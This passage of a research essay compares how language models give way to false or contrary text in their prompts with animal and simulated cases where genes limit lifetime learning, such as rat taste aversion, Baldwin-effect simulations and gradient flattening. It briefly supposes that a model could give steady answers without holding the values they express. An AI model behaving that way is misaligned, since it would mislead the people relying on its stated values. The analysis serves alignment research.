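Pretrained language models fit the theory less well. Li and colleagues gave the same kind of evidence to 14 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. After three anomalous labels, the models' predictions moved by only 9 to 43 per cent of the ideal amount, whereas any Bayesian learner with a prior of at least 0.005 would have moved by more than 80 per cent. No choice of prior reproduced any of the models' curves. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had already found, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language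 Models Bayesian?*, that language models fail a basic requirement of Bayesian learning for data whose order carries no information. The requirement is roughly that a learner's predictions should not drift, on average, as it reads more data that it generated itself. It is therefore safer to treat the law as a summary of how behaviour changes with context than as a description of what happens inside a language model.

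Most tests on language models compare a base model with its post-trained version at one or two amounts of context. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (*Rewired or Gated?*, 2026) inserted false facts into prompts, either as a single sentence or as a short, coherent passage. The Llama base model followed the single sentence 67.5 per cent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 26.3 per cent. With the passage, the rates rose to 98.3 per cent for the base model and 95.4 per cent for the tuned one. The researchers describe the protection that instruction tuning provides as real but narrow, since it nearly disappears when the prompt includes some support for the falsehood.

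But a small drop in a percentage near 100 can be a large drop in odds. Tuning cut the odds of following the single sentence by a factor of about 5.8. If it had cut the odds of following the passage by the same factor, the tuned model would have followed the passage about 91 per cent of the time, slightly less often than it did. This calculation is rough because it pools many different prompts, but it suggests that a lower starting point, which stronger evidence then overcame, could account for most of the pattern. Pandere and colleagues also found that mostly the same attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) resolved the conflict before and after tuning, but with different weights.

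Instruction tuning has a less consistent effect on opinions than on facts. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), it cut the loss of factual accuracy caused by a misleading statement by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the model family. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs and morals, tuning made answers more consistent across contexts for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but less consistent for Gemma-2-9B. Results on facts also varied. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that most base models followed contradictory context at least as often as their tuned versions, but the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed with it 18.1 per cent more than the base version. Neither study shows whether tuning changed the starting point or the rate.

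Some evidence suggests that ordinary post-training can change how much a model gains from examples. *Represented but misread* (2026) gave models 16 labelled examples for telling AI-written text from human text. On chat text, the examples improved the base version of OLMo 2 7B by 0.55 on a standard measure of sensitivity, but the post-trained version by only 0.01. The differences for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B on the same text were small enough to be due to chance, and on textbook passages Qwen3 8B gained more after post-training than before. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models directly to predict mathematical functions from examples, which reduced their errors on new functions at every number of examples. So training can change in-context learning when it targets that learning, although neither study tested resistance to context.

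A model can also stop using an unwanted behaviour that remains in its weights. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied small transformers that had learned information which post-training then stopped rewarding. After supervised fine-tuning, one kind of unrewarded information was still 98 per cent as recoverable from the network as before, but the influence of unrewarded information on the model's decisions had fallen to 15 per cent. Near-total erasure took 50,000 steps of strong weight decay, which constantly pulls all the weights towards zero, and affected only information that helped with neither the reward nor next-token prediction. These experiments did not test whether a few pages of text could bring such information back into use.

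### Selection or temporary learning

The Bayesian law assumes that the unwanted behaviour is already available and that context raises its odds. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to character in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They point to evidence that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant's traits as for other characters' traits, and that fine-tuning and context often both act through these representations. Contrary text would then work by making a different character more likely. They are unsure how complete this account is.

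A rival account treats in-context learning as temporary gradient descent. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can produce the same output as a model whose weights have just taken a training step. The step they had in mind is

ΔW = −(η/N) × Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢᵀ

where the xᵢ and yᵢ are N pairs of inputs and outputs in the context, W is a set of weights that predicts y from x, and η is the size of the step. Take a model y = wx that starts at w = 0 and sees the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). With η at 0.4, one step moves w to 2, and the prediction for x = 3 goes from 0 to 6. An attention layer with suitable weights also gives 6, but its own weights stay the same, and without the two pairs it goes back to predicting 0.

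The researchers then trained such layers on many problems of this kind, and the layers came to match the construction almost perfectly. Here training was the outer process, and learning from each new set of examples was the inner one. The result covers simplified attention on regression problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expected it to explain only part of what larger transformers do.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that those networks had been trained specifically to learn from examples, while language models pick up the ability from ordinary text. They found that in-context learning and gradient descent in LLaMa-7B responded differently to the order of examples and changed the model's outputs differently.

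Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) have since proved a more general equivalence in *Learning without training*. In a standard transformer block, any piece of context has the same effect as a small, specific change in the weights, though the weights don't actually change. The equivalence holds for any prompt, even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper also acknowledges that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss. The equivalence therefore describes what context does, but cannot by itself show that a model has temporarily learned something new.

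If context works like temporary gradient descent, the context window is more like a lifetime of learning. A conversation could then give a model habits that its training never contained, and resistance would limit a real inner learner, much as inherited biases make some lessons hard for an animal. If context instead selects among behaviours already in the weights, it is more like a cue that triggers an inherited trait, as shorter days cause a snowshoe hare to grow a white coat. Biologists call this plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. In that case, override is weaker evidence that learning can overturn what training built, because training also built the behaviour that replaces it.

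Networks can use context both to recognise a familiar task and to learn a new one, a distinction made in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). A model that reads film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" can recognise the task even if the labels are wrong, but if the labels are arbitrary symbols, it has to learn which symbol goes with which kind of review. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes both strategies as Bayesian. One has a prior over only the tasks seen in training, and the other has a prior over the whole range those tasks came from, including unseen tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the strategy a small transformer used depended on how many different processes had generated its training data and how long it had trained.

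For values, selection seems the better guess. Psychopaths and nihilists appear in many books, so a model that starts to answer like one need not have learned anything new. The shape of the learning curve can't confirm this, because Bigelow and colleagues found much the same curve when Llama learned a scrambled set of labels for financial news. A better test would use a value that no one in the training data holds, such as a detailed moral code invented for the experiment, and measure how far examples alone can get a model to apply it to new cases.

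## Animal experiments: how genes limit what is learned in a lifetime

The argument from resistance depends partly on Pope's third condition, which describes evolution as letting lifetime learning run without supervision or limits. Animal experiments can test the part about limits by showing whether genes determine in advance what an animal will learn, and whether breeding can change this.

### Taste and illness in rats

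Psychologists once widely assumed that learning follows the same rules whatever an animal is learning about, so a rat should link any signal it can notice with any consequence about equally well. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) traces one of the main challenges to this view back to a puzzle in John Garcia's research on low doses of radiation. Garcia's rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came in plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where it came in glass ones. The plastic may have given the water a slight taste, which the rats associated with the effects of the radiation.

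In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this with a drinking spout. Each lick gave a rat saccharin-sweetened water and set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some of the rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste and the light-and-noise signal separately.

| What followed drinking | Avoidance of the taste | Avoidance of the light and noise |
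|---|---|---|
| Illness | Strong | Weak |
| Shock | Weak | Strong |

The reversal between the rows counts against two simpler explanations. If tastes were just easier to notice, the shocked rats would have avoided the taste too. If illness were just a harsher punishment than shock, the sick rats would have avoided both signals more than the shocked rats did.

The experiment had no control groups, and critics saw another explanation. A sick rat might be wary of any unfamiliar taste for a while, whether or not it had linked that taste with its illness. Domjan's laboratory found that such effects exist but fade within hours. It then ran an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each rat experienced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either lithium or a shock. The next day, the rats that had received lithium got a shock and those that had received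 a shock got lithium, so every rat in these groups had experienced both. Days later, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had preceded illness or a light that had preceded shock. They showed no detectable learning from the other two combinations.

The same pattern appears in one-day-old rats. Their eyes and ears are still closed, so the researchers used the feel of cardboard instead of a light. Rats that young have had very little time to learn that food causes sickness, so a genetic explanation is much more likely than one based on experience. Domjan adds that although the effect is famous, fewer than a dozen studies have examined it with the full set of comparisons.

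This bias is the standard example of prepared learning. It is not absolute, since rats can learn to avoid a taste paired with shock under other conditions. It also extends to saccharin and lithium injections, which wild rats did not evolve with, presumably because it applies to tastes and illness as broad classes.

### Snakes and flowers in monkeys

Most rhesus monkeys reared in a laboratory do not fear snakes, but they soon learn to if they watch a wild-reared monkey react to a snake with terror. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, asked whether laboratory-reared monkeys would learn to fear any object this way. To make the comparison fair, they edited videotape so that a monkey appeared exactly as frightened of flowers as of snakes.

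Their films showed a monkey that could get food by reaching over an object in an open box. The monkey took the food within seconds when the object was a wooden block, but refused to reach and showed fear for a minute when it was a toy snake. In another version, silk flowers replaced the snake while the footage of the frightened monkey stayed the same. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. Those that saw the snake films came to fear toy snakes, but those that saw the flower films did not come to fear flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys came to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit, so the effect is not simply a difference between animals and plants.

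Cook and Mineka had already tested whether monkeys pay little attention to flowers on a screen. They used the filmed objects as signals for a food reward, and the monkeys learned about as quickly from flowers as from snakes. In another of their earlier experiments, the film showed a monkey that was terrified of flowers and calm around snakes. Two of the 13 monkeys that watched it seem to have become afraid of snakes anyway.

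The monkeys generally feared neither the snake nor the flower at first, so in the terms used for language models, the two had a similar starting point. They differed in rate of change, because the same evidence of danger made the monkeys much more afraid of the snake but hardly more afraid of the flower.

### Weaker evidence from people

In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that people also acquire some fears more readily because those fears protected their ancestors. This might explain why phobias of snakes and heights are common and phobias of electrical outlets are not. Researchers usually test the idea by showing people pictures with electric shocks and measuring how much they sweat. They then show the pictures without the shocks and record how long the response takes to fade (called extinction). If Seligman was right, learned responses to snakes and spiders should fade more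 slowly than responses to flowers or mushrooms.

Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 of these experiments in 2018, with 1,887 participants in all. Only 10 found the slower fading. The reviewers concluded that preparedness does not explain where phobias come from.

Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that counting successes is misleading when most of the experiments were too small to detect the effect. A typical experiment had 54 participants, but detecting an effect of the likely size would take between 100 and 230. The positive results also look too strong to result from selective reporting alone. But the effect shrinks to about 1 per cent of the relevant variation in responses without the results from the research group that first reported it. Del Giudice thinks the effect is probably real, but perhaps too weak to account for phobias.

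Extinction is closer to a trained model's situation than the monkey experiments are, because it concerns how well something already learned persists despite later contrary evidence. The evidence that genes affect which fears an animal picks up is much stronger than the evidence that they make human fears hard to lose.

### Flies that evolved to learn differently

Nobody watched rats or monkeys evolve their biases, so any account of how they arose is partly guesswork. The biologist Aimee Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis that earlier explanations of prepared learning were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking." In 2014 Dunlap and David Stephens published an experiment in which they made such a bias evolve.

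They used fruit flies, which had to choose where to lay their eggs. Bitter-tasting quinine marked food on which the eggs would not survive. A fly could learn to recognise the bad food by its colour or by its smell, and the researchers varied how far each cue could be trusted. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016) describes four experimental worlds, with 10 populations of flies in each:

| World | Colour as a sign of quinine | Smell as a sign of quinine |
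|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always right | Half as reliable |
| 2 | Half as reliable | Always right |
| 3 | Reliable | Reliable |
| 4 | Unreliable | Unreliable |

After 40 generations, the flies from world 2 had become more sensitive to the link between quinine and smell and less sensitive to its link with colour. Learning in the other worlds had also changed to match how reliable the cues were.

The researchers set up the environments and let selection depend on the flies' success at laying eggs, rather than testing flies for learning ability and breeding from the best. In *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), Stephens distinguishes this method, experimental evolution, from artificial selection, in which a breeder picks out a particular trait.

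Dunlap and Stephens measured how much an experience changed the flies' later choices, which corresponds to the rate of change. This readiness to learn is a different trait from an inherited like or dislike of certain colours and smells. An inherited dislike of blue would change a fly's starting point, so it would avoid blue food before it had tasted any, which helps only if blue food is bad in generation after generation. A fly that learns readily from colour may begin with no preference at all, but one bitter mouthful on blue food will have a large effect on where it lays its eggs.

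Bayes' rule shows why reliability should matter. Suppose a fly is choosing between two dishes, and colour identifies the bad one nine times out of ten. One bad experience then justifies a ninefold increase in the odds that a dish of that colour is bad. If colour is right only half the time, the odds should be multiplied by 1, which means ignoring the experience. A fly that learns from it anyway will sometimes abandon a good dish. Over many generations, selection can therefore bring the rate of learning closer to what the evidence justifies. Small transformers trained on cues of varying reliability show a similar dependence on reliability.

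Selection can favour learning even where a fixed preference would be enough. In an earlier experiment, some fly populations had to prefer the same food, either orange or pineapple, in every generation. Populations whose flies could also learn from experience which food to avoid evolved better learning, although the right food never changed. In separate work over 30 generations, Dunlap found that whether learning evolved depended on the combination of how reliable experience was and how constant the best choice remained.

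The flies are strong evidence that evolution sets some limits on lifetime learning. In only 40 generations, selection reduced the influence of a particular kind of experience, much as a developer might train a model to give less weight to a particular kind of text.

### Canalization

Genes can also make a trait tend to develop the same way whatever the environment. This evolved tendency is called canalization. For example, most people grow five fingers on each hand whether or not they were well fed as children, but their height depends much more on diet. The British biologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term "canalization" in 1942 and later showed that breeding can change how much the environment affects a trait.

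In the best-known of these experiments, published in 1953, Waddington exposed fruit-fly pupae to a few hours of heat. About 40 per cent grew into adults with a small cross-vein missing from the wing. Waddington bred from the affected flies, heated their offspring and repeated the cycle. The proportion affected rose, and after more than a dozen generations a few flies lacked the vein without any heating. Biologists call this process genetic assimilation, in which a trait that at first needed an environmental trigger comes to develop without one.

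A simple explanation is that the flies already differed genetically in how close they were to losing the vein, though these differences had no visible effect at normal temperatures. Heat made the closest ones lose it, so Waddington could pick them out. Breeding them brought more of the relevant genes together, until some flies lacked the vein even without heat. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the effect of the heat had entered the genes.

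Waddington also bred from flies that kept the vein in spite of the heat, and in that line vein loss became rarer. This looks like the biological equivalent of training for resistance, although a wing vein isn't learned. The resistant flies may have started further from the threshold, or each degree of heat may have had less effect on them. A test at a single temperature can't distinguish these explanations. The same problem arises for language models, because a test with 10 contrary examples can't show how a model will behave after 40.

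### Lambs raised by goats

In 1992 Keith Kendrick and John Skinner began a study of how far upbringing can change the choice of a mate. They had goats raise newborn lambs and sheep raise newborn kids (21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*). Kendrick (2002), in *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, explains that the fostered animals lived in mixed flocks, where they always had company of their own species, and that some grew up with a foster sibling of their own species.

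The fostered animals came to behave in some ways like their foster species. Goats play and groom themselves more than sheep do, and the lambs raised by goats did more of both than other lambs. The fostered animals' calls, climbing, feeding habits and aggression stayed typical of their own species.

As adults, the animals chose between tethered sheep and goats. Males almost always preferred to socialise and mate with the foster mother's species, although they sometimes mated with their own, especially if they had no alternative. Females' preferences shifted in the same direction, but less strongly. Animals raised by their own mothers in the same mixed flocks chose only their own species, so the change came from the bond with the mother and not from living alongside another species.

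Kendrick and colleagues published these results in 1998. After the first tests, they had moved the fostered animals into flocks of only their own species and retested them every year. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the males' preference was almost unchanged after three years. The females went back to mating only with their own species within one or two years, though they kept some social interest in females of the foster species. Castrating males soon after birth made little difference, and Kendrick suspects that testosterone acting on the brain before birth makes sons more open to the mother's influence.

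The genes may have supplied a rule such as "prefer animals that look like your mother", rather than a preference for sheep or goats that upbringing then overwrote. Under natural conditions this rule almost always produces a preference for the animal's own species, because a lamb's mother is a sheep. Discover reports that Kendrick suggested males use their mother's face as a model. Consistent with this, fostered animals preferred photographs of faces from the foster species. If that is right, the fostered males learned as their genes had prepared them to, but in surroundings where the rule led them to prefer the wrong species. The females' results are harder to interpret, because their return to their own species could reflect either an inherited preference re-emerging or the influence of their new companions.

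The males also show why resistance can be a misleading measure of success, since a value that is hard to shift may have been badly chosen in the first place. Their preference withstood three years of contrary experience, but it was the wrong preference for producing offspring.

### Whether genes can refer to a snake

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot refer directly to anything an animal has to learn about. Each brain forms concepts such as death and family from its own experience, and the neurons that represent them differ from person to person. Genes are fixed before these concepts form, so they can't contain an instruction to attach fear to whichever neurons come to represent death. Genes can build simple circuits that respond to signals such as sweetness or pain, along with rules for learning from those signals. On this view, most human values are learned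 and are only loosely tied to what genes specify.

The monkey experiments seem to contradict this, since monkeys that had never met a snake were ready to fear one. But a circuit can respond to a shape without any concept of the animal. Mice have a midbrain area that detects a dark patch growing overhead, as a diving hawk would appear, and sends them running for cover. A similar circuit tuned to long, winding shapes could make a monkey learn faster from another monkey's alarm. The fear might later attach to everything the monkey knows about snakes, even though its genes specified only a shape. The monkeys' learned fear of rubber toys fits this account. The toy crocodile fits less well, because fear of it would require either a separate detector or a fairly broad one.

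Turner's argument therefore still holds as a claim about direct reference, but it doesn't show that genes have little influence over what animals come to value. Genes can steer learning towards anything with a consistent look, taste or sound. It is much harder for them to steer it towards something like honesty, which has no particular appearance, whereas developers can target honesty directly.

### Whether genes have succeeded in controlling brains

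Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, treats the relationship between genes and brains as an alignment problem that nature has solved fairly well. Genes are slow and can't perceive anything, but they build brains that are quick and flexible. Miller compares genes to humans trying to control a superintelligent AI. Yet animals in millions of species mostly eat, avoid predators, find mates and look after their young, all of which helps spread their genes.

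Miller credits this to a large number of specific motives. He argues that a brain that pursued genetic success as a single general goal would do badly, because the evidence about success arrives too late. Many invertebrates die before they see their offspring, so they can't learn which mates to choose by seeing how their offspring turn out. Most animals also can't perceive the harm that inbreeding does to later generations, but they avoid it because lineages that lacked the aversion did worse. Miller uses this to attack what he calls blank-slate accounts of the mind, in which a few crude rewards shape everything else. He includes shard theory, an account of values that Turner and Pope helped to develop.

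A reader who works on reward circuits for AI replied that this misdescribes the opposing view. The reader also thinks human reward circuitry is complicated, and guesses that a fair description of the hypothalamus, a small brain region that governs drives such as hunger, would take a few thousand lines of code. The dispute is partly about how much of a specific motive comes from such circuits and how much comes from similar brains growing up in similar surroundings.

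Miller recommends caution and does not conclude that aligning AI will be easy. The animals alive today descend from the rare successes, while countless others died with motives that served them badly, and humans can't tolerate failures on that scale. The same reader objected that the number of failures doesn't show how hard the problem was, because evolution solves every problem by enormous amounts of trial and error, even problems that an engineer would find simple. That objection seems right, and it weakens the pessimistic lesson. But evolution's success is still open to doubt, because lineages whose motives failed badly enough have died out and can't be counted.

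### Limits without correction

In these experiments, genes influence learning mostly through a few adjustable settings: how much weight an animal gives to a cue, as in the flies; which consequences it will link with that cue, as in the rats; and how long a preference stays open to revision, which apparently differs between rams and ewes. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* reviews research on several more, including how large a sample an animal should learn from and how long its memories should last.

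These settings are coarse, applying to whole classes of experience. That can be an advantage, because a bias about tastes and illness will also cover poisons that no ancestor met. But coarseness weakens one test proposed for language models, which checks whether resistance carries over to new kinds of contrary text. Inherited biases also carry over to new cases, at least when those cases share a taste, a shape or some other feature that genes can specify.

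The experiments therefore contradict what Pope's third condition says about limits, but not what it says about correction. The flies' learning changed only because some mothers left more surviving offspring than others, and nothing in a surviving egg recorded whether its mother had learned the right lesson or been lucky.

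## Computer simulations of evolution in creatures that learn

In a computer simulation of evolution, a researcher can read every gene in every generation and see how much of the creatures' behaviour has been fixed by selection and how much has been left to learning. Most such simulations concern the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. If animals that can learn a useful skill survive better than others, genes that make the skill easier to learn will spread. After many generations the animals may be born with the skill, even though nothing they learned passed into their genes. The process resembles Waddington's genetic assimilation, except that the trait first appears through learning rather than exposure to heat.

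The effect depends on learning having a drawback as well as a benefit. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* points out that learning can speed up evolution but also uses resources. If learning used no resources and always worked, an animal born with a skill would have no advantage over one that had to learn it.

### One right combination in a million

The best-known simulation comes from Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, rebuilt it and gives the full settings:

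1. Each of 1,000 creatures has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it open to learning.
2. In the first generation, each gene has a 25 per cent chance of being right, a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and a 50 per cent chance of being open.
3. During its life, a creature guesses settings for its open connections at random, up to 1,000 times. It stops if all 20 connections are right.
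4. Its fitness is 1 + 19 × (1,000 − *i*)/1,000, where *i* is the number of guesses it used. A creature born with everything right scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1.
5. Fitter creatures are more likely to become parents. Each child receives a mixture of its parents' genes as they were at birth, so it inherits none of their guesses.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a creature with 19 of its 20 connections right is no fitter than one with none right. Without genes that leave connections open for learning to set, a creature would have to be born with all 20 right, and there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. Evolution never found the right one when the simulation was run without learning.

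A creature with open genes can succeed as long as none of its genes is wrong. About three in 1,000 creatures in the first generation meet this condition (0.75^20). A typical creature in this group has 13 open genes, so it would need about 8,000 guesses on average. With only 1,000, it has roughly one chance in nine of succeeding. A creature that succeeds scores more than 1, even if it takes most of its life. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning therefore gives value to a partial set of right genes that would otherwise be useless.

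In Harvey's runs, very successful creatures typically appeared between generations 5 and 15. Within about 10 generations of the first one, at least half of the population's genes usually came from it, and wrong genes soon disappeared.

### Why some genes stay open

After that, progress slowed sharply. A creature with *q* open genes and no wrong ones needs about 2^*q* guesses. With five open genes it needs about 32, giving a fitness of 1 + 19 × 968/1,000, or 19.39. The fitness values below are Harvey's, and the last column follows from them.

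| Open genes | Average guesses needed, with no limit | Expected fitness | Gain from fixing one more gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.87 | 48% |
| 8 | 256 | 15.23 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 19.39 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 19.85 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 20.00 | – |

Hinton and Nowlan themselves wrote that there was "very little selective pressure" to fix the last few connections. The number that stayed open is less certain. Harvey read their published graph as levelling off with about 45 per cent of genes still open, barely below the initial 50 per cent, but Harvey's own 20 runs ended with between 6 and 20 per cent open after 500 generations. Harvey could not explain the higher figure, but suggested that the original program had a quirk or that the graph was drawn by hand and only meant to be approximate. The lower range is therefore safer to use.

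Weak selection is only part of the explanation, because even a gain of 0.2 per cent would add up over enough generations in a very large population. With only 1,000 creatures, chance differences in who reproduces, known as genetic drift, can outweigh that gain. The first successful creature happens to have certain genes open, and its many descendants inherit that pattern. If 30 per cent of the population then has a particular gene open and selection is negligible, there is a 30 per cent chance that every creature eventually will. Once that happens, no creature carries the fixed version of the gene, and without mutation selection cannot restore it. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one gene was open in every creature by generation 500.

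Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the 1987 paper had shown only that selection favours the ability to learn, and that demonstrating the Baldwin effect also requires the open genes to disappear. They ran the simulation until all the creatures were genetically identical and repeated it at least 100,000 times. All 20 genes became fixed correctly in about 17 per cent of runs, after an average of roughly 2,000 generations. They put the chance of reaching this fully inborn solution without learning at about one in 10 million.

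They also found that the chance of fixing every gene was highest when creatures had about 250 guesses. It fell when they had more, because open genes then put them at so little disadvantage. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* found a similar pattern in evolved networks, where a moderate amount of learning sped up genetic change more than no learning or a lot of it. But when Fontanari and Santos let creatures inherit different numbers of guesses, selection favoured the larger numbers. This is partly because the fitness formula gives a creature with a larger allowance a higher score even when it uses the same number of guesses.

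These results offer one reason why an outer process may leave an inner one more freedom than it needs. The extra freedom reduces fitness too little for selection to remove it. In this simulation, that freedom can't lead a creature to learn the wrong combination, because only one combination counts as success and a creature stops guessing once it finds it. A language model that is open to its context, however, can be led away from a good answer as well as towards one.

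The creatures also need to be able to tell when they have succeeded. Hinton and Nowlan take the goal for granted in their simulation, but they say in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. They add that some traits that are now inborn may once have been goals of an animal's ancestors.

### Inherited goals that direct learning

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman described a simulated world in which the goals evolved as well. It is the closest simulated case of inherited values directing what a creature learns. As Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993), creatures moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. They died if they ran out of energy or a predator caught them, and could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. Their success depended on surviving and reproducing in this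 world, not on a fitness formula.

Each creature had two neural networks. An evaluation network took in what the creature could see and its own condition, and gave the situation a score. Its weights came from the genes and never changed during life. An action network chose which way to move. It also started with inherited weights, but learning changed them. The signal for learning was

*r* = *E*(situation now) − *E*(situation one step earlier)

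where *E* is the score from the evaluation network. If a step towards a plant raised the score from 0.4 to 0.7, *r* was 0.3, and the creature became more likely to make the same move in similar situations. If the score fell, the move became less likely. A creature whose genes gave high scores to predators would have learned to approach predators by exactly the same procedure.

Populations with both evolution and learning survived longest. Those with learning alone survived almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman published no statistical tests and no code, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, of up to 2,000 steps each.

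| Creatures | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The order of the three main groups is the same as in 1991, but evolution alone did worse than moving at random, and adding evolution to learning extended survival by only 6 per cent. The limit of 2,000 steps per trial may explain some of this. According to *Out of Control*, a journalist's account of Ackley's work, successful individuals in the original world could live for 25,000 steps, so 2,000 steps gives inherited goals little time to improve or deteriorate.

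The inherited goals did change in the original runs. Mitchell and Forrest report that in early generations the genes that made creatures value being near food stayed fairly constant across the population, while the genes for the starting weights of the action network varied. Later the pattern reversed. By then, creatures were born tending to approach food, so they no longer had to learn it, and the genes for valuing food began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect. Mitchell and Forrest add that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

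This failure differs from leaving too many genes open. The behaviour lasted, but selection stopped maintaining the value that had originally taught it. Someone who watched only how the creatures moved could have missed the change. If the food had later changed its appearance, creatures with altered goals might have had no reliable way to relearn what to eat, although this is an inference, not a result from the experiment.

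The same thing could happen in a language model if post-training made good replies so automatic that they no longer depended on whatever first produced them. That is one way a model could give steady answers without holding the values they express. But the comparison is loose, because developers do not give a language model a separate evaluation network that stays fixed while the rest of it learns from a conversation.

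Later simulations are more elaborate. *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) evolved the bodies of simulated creatures, each of which had to learn to control its own body, and also reported a Baldwin effect. When the challenges stay the same for many generations and slow learning is a disadvantage, evolution can produce bodies that make learning faster. In this case, inheritance helped learning rather than restricting it.

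*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) comes closer to a fixed limit. In one version, evolution changes one group of a network's layers, and learning during life changes another. But the researchers chose this split themselves, and they warn that it does not demonstrate a Baldwin effect. They also note that most simulations of the effect use simple strings of genes in worlds that change slowly or not at all. This is a reason to trust the mechanism in these studies more than the exact percentages.

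### Whether the pressure also fades in gradient descent

Natural selection can also follow a gradient, so weak selection may have a counterpart in AI training. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* derives a version of gradient-following selection that includes chance, in which a simulated lineage climbs the logarithm of fitness in noisy steps. Where fitness is nearly flat, the gradient is small and noise matters more. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, for example, the log-fitness of a creature with five open genes is only 0.03 below the maximum.

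The loss used in training flattens out in a similar way. Suppose a model choosing between a good reply and a bad one gives the good one probability *p*. With the usual loss, −log *p*, one training example pushes up the log-odds of the good reply with a strength of 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.5 at *p* = 0.5 to 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. Once a model resists the contrary text in its training conversations, those conversations barely change it further.

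Training on short conversations may also fail to favor a good solution over a poor one. In the earlier worked example, the model with the lower starting point and the model with a rate of zero were equally safe after 10 contrary examples, but only the second was still safe after 40. Training on 10-example conversations would hardly change either model. Some of the residual override measured in fine-tuning experiments could persist for this reason, much as open genes persist when they add only a few guesses to a creature's search. This is an inference from the shape of the loss, and no simulation of evolution can confirm it.

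If this is right, residual override is weak evidence that a model would resist further training, because it may show only that the training conversations contained too few failures to learn from.

Developers can remedy that by deliberately adding new contexts. After 40 contrary examples, the model with the lower starting point would almost never give the good reply, so each conversation of that length would produce a push of nearly 1, about a thousand times the push from the conversations it already handles well. The equivalent for Hinton and Nowlan's creatures would be a shorter life. With 50 guesses instead of 1,000 and the same formula otherwise, a creature with five open genes would score about 10.3 on average instead of 19.4, and selection to fix those genes would be strong. But a population that started with only 50 guesses would rarely find the right combination, so an experimenter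 would do better to start with long lives and shorten them later, a sequence that natural selection cannot plan.

Drift also works differently in training. Once every creature in a population without mutation has a gene open, the gene stays open, but a weight in a neural network can move again whenever a new example produces an error.

Hinton and Nowlan also explain why an animal's genes could not easily record what it had learned, even if biology allowed it. Something would have to work backwards from the adult's behaviour, through learning and development, to the genetic changes that would produce it. Gradient descent can do a comparable calculation because, as Pope points out, it acts on the weights that compute the behaviour. Ackley and Littman tested how much it helps to inherit learned improvements, using about a million simulated individuals whose "bodies" were copies of their genes,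 which made working backwards unnecessary. *Out of Control* reports that evolution with this kind of inheritance found solutions almost twice as good as those from ordinary natural selection, at least on the complicated problems they tried.

Fixing more traits is not always better, however. Hinton and Nowlan distinguish the Baldwin effect from the more familiar argument that learning is useful when the environment is unpredictable. Developers cannot predict which documents or requests a model will read, so the model has to stay open to them. Developers want honesty in almost every conversation, which makes it a better candidate for fixing.

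Longer training conversations may also change which solution gradient descent finds. A low starting point becomes an impractical defence as conversations lengthen, so training on long ones should lower the rate of change itself, whereas training on short ones can leave it almost unchanged.

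## Experiments on small transformers: when a network trusts its weights over its context

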